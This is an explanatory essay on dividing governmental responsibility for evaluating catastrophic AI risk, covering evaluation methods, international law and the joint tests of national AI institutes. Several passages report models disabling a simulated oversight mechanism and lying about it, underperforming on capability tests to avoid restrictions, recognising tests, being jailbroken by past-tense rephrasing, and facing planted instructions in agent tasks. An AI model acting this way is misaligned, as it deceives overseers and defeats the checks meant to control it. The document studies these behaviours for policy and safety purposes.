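# Assigning responsibility among governments for evaluating catastrophic AI risk

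## What governments would have to divide among themselves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has learned from very large amounts of data and can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up to assess the evidence, notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models. The users are spread much more widely, and over a billion people use conversational AI each week. Several governments now test frontier models for abilities that could lead to a disaster, but states have not agreed on which government should test which model, whose verdict should count, and who must then act on it.

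### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk that people will misuse an AI model, or lose control of it, in a way that causes mass casualties or other harm as large and as hard to reverse. This definition leaves out many real harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

One risk is that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can gather scattered published information, fit it to what the user is trying to do, and work out why a laboratory step failed. In one study the report cites, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Several developers (the companies that train frontier models) added safeguards to their 2025 releases because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Experts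 disagree about how much help from a model raises the danger, since an attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill.

The second danger is cyberattack, where the evidence has changed fastest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in the spring of 2026, unreleased models found large numbers of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when they were using advanced models. Defenders did this work, but an attacker with the same model could have looked for similar flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power grids.

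The third, loss of control, is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues break it into three conditions: the system has the abilities needed to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the chance to do so. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. On evidence up to December 2025, the reviewers judged that no system had the abilities for a real loss of control. They also found that some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

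### What an evaluation can show

An evaluation is testing and analysis meant to show what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation done before the developer releases the model. Britain was early in giving this work to a national institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's methods.

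In the cheapest capability tests, the model answers a set of questions and another model grades its answers against a key written by experts. In an agent test, evaluators give the model software tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" (a hidden piece of data) inside a target computer. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an adversary would. The most informative and slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as internet search. Because asking volunteers to make a pathogen would be unsafe, these studies use harmless stand-ins, and evaluators then have to argue that the stand-in resembles the real thing.

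A capability test gives roughly a lower bound on what a model can do, because a determined user with better prompts, extra tools or further training may get more out of the model than the testers did in the time they had. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outsiders built software around a model and drew out stronger hacking skills than pre-release tests had found. Scores can also overstate a model's ability if its training data included the answers.

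Tests of behaviour put a model in a situation where it could deceive, cheat or resist shutdown, and record what it does. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. During some evaluations, o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a trap. If a model acts differently when its surroundings look like a test, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Capability scores can be affected too. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

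Testing safeguards means trying to break them. Testers who succeed have proved that there is a hole, but a failure shows only that they found none with the access and time they had. Researchers have got past some models' refusals just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

For these reasons, an evaluation can show that a system is dangerous much more reliably than it can show that one is safe. Staff of the AI Security Institute wrote in their early account that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, went further in July 2026, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Whoever receives the results must therefore still decide how to act on them.

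### Six tasks

Evaluating a model involves at least six separate jobs, and different governments could do them.

- Setting the standard. Someone decides which models need testing, for which dangers, and where the capability thresholds lie, meaning the levels of measured ability at which further duties or consultations begin. Developers mostly write these thresholds themselves at present, although 27 countries and the European Union recognised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 that governments have a role in them.
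- Obtaining access. The version on sale to the public is not enough. The AI Security Institute asks for a variant without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, for the ability to switch safeguards off and to train the model further, and for regular talks with the developer's own engineers.
- Testing. This takes skilled staff, computers and, for weapons, knowledge that states keep secret. The British institute's plan has automated checks first, which take a few days to run. Worrying results lead to a week or two of partly manual work, and a large jump in ability to several weeks of expert probing.
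- Judging the result. A score becomes a verdict only once someone has decided how the measured ability could lead to harm and how much risk is tolerable. Two governments could accept the same data and reach opposite conclusions.
- Acting on it. A government might demand better safeguards, delay a release, forbid a sale, or warn its hospitals and network operators.
- Informing others. Findings often contain trade secrets, working methods for defeating safeguards, or hints for weapon-makers. The British institute limits them even among its own staff to those who need to know, so a foreign government may get the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

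The tasks depend on one another, which affects how governments can divide them. A government that judges test results without running the tests has to trust another government's laboratory. Mutual recognition, in which one state agrees to accept another's evaluation instead of repeating it, formalises that trust, but it covers only the testing and perhaps the judging. A state that recognises a foreign test still has to decide what to do if the result is bad. A government that tests but cannot act on the results can only try to persuade others to act.

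### Concentrated development, dispersed harm

Governments would have little need to divide responsibility for evaluation if every country built its own models and could evaluate them itself, but a few countries build most of them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of all these models. The computing shares cover only the supercomputers that researchers know about, and many notable models are far from the frontier. Frontier development is probably more concentrated than the model count suggests.

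The ability to check models is just as uneven. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Yet a weapon or malware made with a model's help can do damage far from where the model was trained. Poorer countries are likely to suffer most because they are less able to absorb an attack. Safeguards may also protect their people less well, because models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

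In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how likely such harm is. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, and participants rated those they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the following five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

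Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to about 12% with pragmatic mitigation. For AI systems pursuing unintended goals, the average fell from about 17% to 9%. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at 10% or more under business as usual, and none fell below 5% with mitigation. These probabilities cannot be added together, because one disaster might count under several risks.

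These estimates also need to be discounted, or at least read carefully. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisational-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so 21% is not an estimate of the chance of mass killing. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The study still supports a more modest conclusion, that a large group of people who know the field do not regard the risk of catastrophe within five years as negligible and think ordinary precautions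 would reduce it without removing it.

More relevant to the division of labour, the study also asked participants to rate seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Participants rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave the public only minimal to moderate responsibility. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which included governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that such a gap between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. Airline passengers, for example, are at risk in a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one, and binding standards, enforcement and liability law hold them to that duty. Those mechanisms are new or missing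 for AI.

But the category covers all governments, so the participants held governments responsible without having to say which ones. Of these participants, 79% came from Europe or North America. People exposed to a risk that arises in their own country can at least press their government to act, but a person in Nairobi has no such influence over the US or Chinese government.

### Grounds for assigning the tasks

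The most obvious candidate is the home state, which has legal authority over the developer. It can compel access and stop a release before anyone is exposed. It is also the only state that can reach models the developer uses in-house and never sells, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. But the home state has a conflict of interest. Governments increasingly treat AI as a source of economic and strategic strength, so the home state gains from its developers' speed while people in other countries bear part of the risk.

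A market state is one where a model built elsewhere is sold or used. Its own people are exposed to the model's risks, which gives it a reason and a right to ask questions, and it can keep the model off its market until it gets answers. This threat works only if the developer values the market. It works poorly against models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. Banning sales also does not stop an attacker abroad from using the model against that state.

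Some would instead assign responsibility to the states that host the computing power. A state could require a test before it lets a developer train or run a frontier model in a data centre on its territory. This would mostly hand the job back to the United States and China, although a few others have some leverage through the supply chain, because one European company, ASML, and one East Asian company, TSMC, dominate their steps in making advanced chips. Rules that count only the computing power used in training would miss some improvements, since developers now also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

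Dividing the work by expertise would produce yet another allocation. It would favour states with established institutes and classified knowledge of weapons, whether or not they have large AI companies. It would also favour countries not usually considered AI powers for some of the work, because testing whether safeguards hold in Swahili or Tigrinya requires people who speak those languages.

Finally, states could give some or all of the tasks to a joint body. Small countries would then not each have to pay for a laboratory, and rival states might both accept the body's findings. But negotiations would be long, states would lose some freedom to set their own rules, and more people would hold dangerous information. The body would also still need the cooperation of the developer's home state to get access to an unreleased model, unless the developer volunteered it.

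## What international law already asks of the state where a model is built

Customary international law is the body of unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. One of these rules concerns dangers that begin in one country and cause harm in another. When no treaty covers a danger, this rule applies by default and puts the main duty on the state where the danger begins.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, traces the rule to a case about a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes drifted into the US state of Washington. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The Court stated the rule more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned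 mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent significant harm, but it does not have to guarantee that none occurs. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that this duty requires laws, procedures and enforcement that reach private companies as well as public bodies. A state must also seek the scientific information it needs, assess risks and, where appropriate, notify and consult other states. It must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious, and capable states must do more than poor ones, so the United States and China could hardly argue that they lack the means. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the law firm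 Slaughter and May, in *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, expects this one to be especially influential because all fifteen judges adopted it.

### Assessing the risk beforehand

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, turned the general duty into a procedure. Its 19 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply to lawful activities, so a state can object to how its neighbour supervises a factory without having to argue that the factory is illegal. The Commission calls the state where the activity takes place the "state of origin", which for a frontier model will normally be the home state.

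The state of origin must find out which activities on its territory could cause significant harm abroad. Operators need its permission to carry out these activities or to make a major change to them, such as using a new technology on a large scale. Under article 7, the state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the state must notify the countries that would likely suffer the harm, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Any of them can ask for consultations. The Commission deliberately gave them no veto, so if consultations fail, the state of origin may still go ahead, though it must take their interests into account.

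Article 7 bears most directly on evaluation, but it leaves much to each state. The state decides who carries out the assessment, and the Commission observed that the operator normally does so under government guidelines. The Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority, inside or outside government, to review the operator's work, and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. National law determines what the assessment must contain, as long as it covers possible harm abroad. If a developer tested its own model and sent the report to a national institute, its government might therefore well have complied.

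The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, as *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* recalls (Pemmaraju, 2023, a former International Law Commission special rapporteur on the subject). The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles bind states only as far as they match customary international law, and judicial decisions are the best guide to how far they do.

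In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, despite Argentina's strenuous objections (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina sued, and the International Court of Justice (2010) held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial project could do significant harm across a border. The other state must receive the assessment before the authorities give environmental approval, according to *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*, a post on the legal blog International Law Observer. But the court declined to specify what the assessment must contain.

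In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice also ruled that Uruguay should not have authorised the mill, or even laid its foundations, while the two countries were still negotiating. That ruling rests on a 1975 treaty about the river, though the judges thought the treaty consistent with the general duty of good faith. Once the negotiating period had ended, Uruguay could build at its own risk, and the Court declined to decide whether the mill should go ahead. Argentina also wanted Uruguay to have to prove the mill harmless, but the Court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, although the defending state should help by supplying evidence it holds. According to the Court's press release, Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its duty to protect the river.

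### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They focus on human extinction, which is narrower than catastrophic risk. They point out that the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI, does not specifically address extinction, so they look for a duty in more general international law.

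1. Many experts warn that AI could end human life. They do not agree on the probability, but they generally accept that it is above zero.
2. The harm would be irreversible. If people lose control of a system far more intelligent than they are, and its aims conflict with their survival, they may get no second attempt.
3. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures against such harm. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law that now extends from the environment to any existential risk.
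4. The right to life in human rights law gives states a positive obligation to protect people, in addition to the ban on taking life.
5. Read together with the precautionary principle, that obligation covers threats of uncertain probability. States must therefore regulate AI without waiting for proof.

If the argument for a duty to regulate works, it probably also implies some duty to evaluate. The two duties are not quite the same, but a government can hardly regulate a danger sensibly without trying to measure it, and due diligence already includes risk assessment.

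### Does the duty reach AI?

It is doubtful whether building a model counts as a hazardous activity under the 2001 articles. The International Law Commission limited them to harm through "physical consequences", mainly to exclude matters such as monetary policy. In its commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone decides to use the weapons, because that harm would come from the decision and not from the nature of the material.

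By this reasoning, a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help resembles the person who fires the weapon, so misuse might fall outside the articles. Loss of control looks more like the accidental explosion, though the home state could reply that software lacks the physical quality the Commission had in mind. A claimant could point out that the Commission refused to list hazardous activities because technology would soon make any list out of date, and that it defined harm to include injury to people and property. The *Corfu Channel* rule has no physical requirement, but it applies only to what a state knows about. The Court's rulings of 2010 and 2025 concern the environment, so a claimant would have to persuade the judges to extend them by analogy.

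More than one state can also have authority over the same model. The Commission made territory the main test of which state has the duty, and where several states have authority over one activity, it put the duty on each of them. If a company has its headquarters in one country, trains a model in a second and runs it for customers from a third, all three governments could have a duty to assess it.

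The duty can apply even when the probability of harm is uncertain. The articles expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm. Under them, risk also depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot escape the duty by failing to investigate. In 2025 the International Court of Justice endorsed the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's view that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government would struggle to deny that such indications exist for cyberattack after models found software flaws in the spring of 2026.

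In 2025 the Court treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules, which is not enough to support Druzin and colleagues' claim that it creates an obligation of its own. They concede that lawyers still debate its exact contours. Their conclusion may hold without that claim, since the judges also made precaution part of due diligence, but it is unclear how much regulation due diligence would require. The Court called the standard for climate change stringent because scientific evidence had established the risk beyond dispute. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about loss of control, so a government that studied the question in good faith and chose light rules could say that it had been diligent.

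The right to life is not subject to the physical limit, because it protects people against threats to their lives in general. But under the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes this right to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far that extends abroad. If attackers used an American model to disable a hospital in Nairobi, the United States might not have breached any duty to the patients by failing to test the model. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, which leaves only customary human rights law there.

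Distance hardly matters for extinction, because it threatens the home state's own population along with everyone else. A government that protected its own people from it would protect people elsewhere too. The right-to-life argument is therefore strongest for the most extreme risk, where the evidence is thinnest, and weaker for a disaster that harms only foreigners.

International law does not ordinarily treat a company's acts as those of its government. But the International Court of Justice, considering private emitters of greenhouse gases, said that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, even if their conduct is not attributed to it. The Swiss government accepted this kind of responsibility after the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, acknowledging that it had regulated its pharmaceutical industry too loosely.

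This makes the home state responsible for poor oversight, not for everything its developers do. A state that enforced sound rules would probably have met its duty even if a developer hid a dangerous test result and a catastrophe followed. But if the state never required an assessment, it could be in breach before anyone was harmed. Damage matters only for compensation, which requires the injured state to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its loss. That would be hard if the attacker had combined several models, or could have done the same with one from another country.

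An injured state can always invoke another state's responsibility. In the climate opinion, the Court held that even states that were not injured may demand an end to a breach, though not compensation for themselves, because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. It is unclear whether hospitals and power grids are commons in this sense.

A claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, as Argentina and Uruguay had in their river treaty. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China has none in force, so Kenya would have no obvious way to take either country to the court. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, but the opinion would not be binding.

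### What the home state would owe

If courts extended the rule to frontier models, the home state would be responsible for nearly all of the six tasks in an evaluation.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The home state, drawing on accepted international standards |
| Obtaining access | The home state, through its power to refuse permission |
| Testing | The developer, or whomever the home state chooses |
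| Judging the result | An authority that the home state designates |
| Acting on it | The home state, after consulting the states at risk |
| Informing others | The home state, which may hold back secrets |

The procedure is harder to apply to a model than to a pulp mill. A mill on a border river threatens one neighbour, but the home state of a widely available model might have to notify nearly every government. The International Law Commission expected most cases to involve only a few states and suggested that, when more were involved, information could go through international organisations. Six months is also a long time to hold back a model, given that the British institute plans several weeks for even its most thorough testing.

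Other governments might learn little from the notice. Under article 14, the home state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much information as it can. The state could still provide, to use the Commission's example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. For a model that can find flaws in software or advise on pathogens, the state would probably withhold the test results that another government needs to judge whether the evaluation was any good.

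The law also does not name anyone else to check the quality of the work. A state that suspects a danger can ask the home state to look again, but it must document its reasons, which is difficult without access to the model. If the two cannot settle a dispute or agree within six months on how to settle it, either can call for a fact-finding commission under article 19. They need only consider the commission's report in good faith, and even this procedure would require the states to have adopted the articles as a treaty. A market state can write testing duties into its own statutes, as the European Union has. A standing outside examiner would require a new treaty. Otherwise, states can go to court, which is slow. When the judges ruled on the mill in April 2010, after weighing conflicting reports from experts on both sides, it had been making pulp for more than two years.

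## The network of national institutes and its joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union have tested AI models together without a treaty, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Until December 2025, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are national institutes and government offices that do similar work.

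The Network grew out of a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, which governments released at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The members first met in San Francisco that November, where they signed a mission statement and reviewed the results of a first joint test (Jackson, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, 2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, the other main home of frontier developers, is not a member.

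The Network's job is technical. Its aims include common approaches to interpreting tests and sharing information, according to the US Department of Commerce, whose institute was the first chair. The Network has no authority over companies, so it cannot demand access to a model or hold back a release. Members keep their powers at home, which differ a lot. The EU has a binding AI law, while the British institute cannot compel a developer to disclose anything or change a model, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Britain has tested unreleased American models with the developers' permission.

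### A pilot with easy questions

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text does not answer, to check whether the model invents answers. The institutes wanted to know whether separate laboratories would get the same result, so it did not matter that the questions were too easy for the model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the scores.

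| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the arithmetic test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

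The reading test used the F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it gave. The gap in scores came from a deliberate difference in prompting. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic ones. Debugging could not remove the gap, because each score was correct for the prompts that institute used. The British and American margins of error were under half a point, but they covered only the chance variation within each institute's own set-up. If governments had set a capability threshold at 80, the American institute would have found the model above it and the other two would have found it below.

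The institutes discussed several remedies, including registering experiments in advance, agreeing on how to report negative results, and publishing how much scores vary across several ways of prompting. The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap.

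### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the members published in February 2025. Most of it tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. The institutes took 699 prompts from public collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model out of its rules ("jailbreaking"). They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though some translations were incomplete. They then gave the English and translated prompts to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B.

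Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had a third model grade the answers. Institutes with fluent speakers then checked the answers by hand, each covering one to three languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones to see whether running the model on a different set-up changed the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In five languages, including Mandarin and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

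The automated grader's scores were fairly similar across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that human readers found mistakes in its grades, especially in languages with less training text, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government without its own human readers could therefore have accepted a reassuring score that was wrong. The human check was also limited, since most languages had few reviewers and the main results came from a single run.

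A smaller part of the exercise tested hacking. The British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a test that France had built for internal use. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand, and they reported that this saved much of the work they had done after the pilot to reconcile results.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) is much more critical of this division of labour and calls Kenya's part in the language tests "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise, built the tools and ran the models. Kenya worked on the results, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The criticism is fair if each country is meant to be able to check a model itself. But anyone could download both models, so Kenya was probably limited more by computing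 power and staff than by permission. Access would be a harder problem with a frontier model that only its developer can run.

### Agents

The members published a third exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. It tested models as agents working with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

For Singapore's part of the joint test, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were plainly malicious requests, which the agent should refuse. Others were harmless requests, but the agent would encounter a planted instruction while carrying them out, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group were harmless requests that were vague or hid a risk, where a careful agent would ask a question or leave out a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agent could do no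 real harm. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which gave it more influence over the content than it had before.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the earlier language exercise, the best result for any kind of harm was about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that safeguards for conversation do not carry over well to agents. Pass rates were only slightly higher in English overall, and the smaller model's were no higher.

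The pass rate is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. An agent failed some of the harmless tasks if it could not use the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that used tools poorly could therefore score as low as one that behaved dangerously. A few agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up a false identity as asked, but added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

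The institutes had changed their grading since the language exercise. They used two models as judges instead of one, and kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. The human graders now also recorded whether an answer was coherent and whether the agent had invented anything. They disagreed with one model judge on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23–41%. The model judges were usually more lenient.

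For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models from a common starting point and then varied the settings. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The tests were the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 generally easier ones from the Intercode set. The choice of test affected the success rate most. More randomness in the output lowered the success rate of one model but not the other, while changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

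Luck mattered more, since on about half of the Intercode tasks the same model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. A government that allowed only one attempt could easily have misjudged the model. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. It recommends trying out settings on a few tasks first, raising the token limit until further increases stop helping, and checking that every task is solvable.

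These results are mildly encouraging for shared testing. In the pilot, small differences had moved the scores by several points, but with a common set-up most single changes had little effect. However, the institutes tested only two models and a few variations, and they warned that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget.

### A new name and a British coordinator

The British and American institutes, which had led the pilot, both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both now concentrate on security risks, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The Network also dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain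 became its coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and presented public trust as the way to get more people to use AI. In February 2025 the members had put more emphasis on public safety and national security, and had named chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where accurate tests mattered most. The network continued its work on methods under the new name, but the stated reason for that work had shifted towards adoption.

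As coordinator, Britain undertook to lead the writing of guidance. A first step was UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which appeared in February 2026 and set out eight points on which the members agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
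- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state their uncertainty and use realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, and several points address problems that the joint tests revealed. The five open questions are closer to what governments would have to settle before they could rely on each other's evaluations.

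- Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and staff are short? France later advised them to start from the decision that the work will inform and to use light tests before deeper ones.
- What should they share? Canada argued for openness about aims and methods, with exceptions for material such as weapons-related test data and ways of defeating safeguards.
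- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including the tools and safeguards around the model? Singapore's answer was to build realistic test environments and to look at how a system reaches its result as well as at the result.

The replies from France, Canada and Singapore came out around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes wrote them, so they do not commit the other members. The question about risk models matters most for catastrophic risk, because two institutes without a shared risk model could interpret the same score differently.

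### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models built by other companies. It takes them step by step through automated testing, in which software or another model grades the answers.

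1. State why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure, including what it leaves out.
2. Choose an existing test that fits. Look at individual questions, and check whether the leading models already score too high for the test to separate them and whether the answers may have been in their training data.
3. Write the protocol. Grade every model by the same criteria, but allow the prompts to differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
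4. Improve the prompts and settings on one part of the questions and keep another part for the final score. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the questions go to tuning and 20–30% to the final test, with a handful set aside for early exploration.
5. Start with small runs, then keep complete logs along with the model version, the settings and the name of the company that hosts the model.
6. Look for errors. The model may have found the answers online, switched off a check or recognised the test, and a badly configured host may have made it perform worse than it should.

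The fourth step addresses a weakness the pilot left unresolved. The American team got a higher reading score partly by putting more work into its prompt, which is legitimate if the goal is to find the model's best performance. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt on the same questions may end up measuring how well the prompt fits them. Keeping a separate set of questions for the final test guards against this. The Network also tells evaluators to check a model used as a judge against human grades on a representative sample, as the institutes had learned to do in their own exercises.

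The guidance covers only a small part of what a government would need. The Network left out uplift studies and tests of safeguards, agents, specialised expert abilities, and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. These methods bear most directly on weapons and loss of control. The Network points to other bodies' guidance for some of them, and its members plan to work on agents next. It also excluded the design of new tests and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score is a reason to delay a release.

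### Did the United States withdraw?

Rost writes that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating role is increasingly nominal. If so, the loss would be serious, because many frontier developers are based in the United States. But Rost's source is a statement by the research institute AI Now about the renaming of the British institute in February 2025. The statement is weak support for a claim about American policy, and it came five months before the members published their tests of agents.

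The claim has some basis. The United States helped run the pilot, but Vij and colleagues and Seah and colleagues each list nine participants in the later exercises, and the United States is the only member missing. The Australian government names the same participants in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

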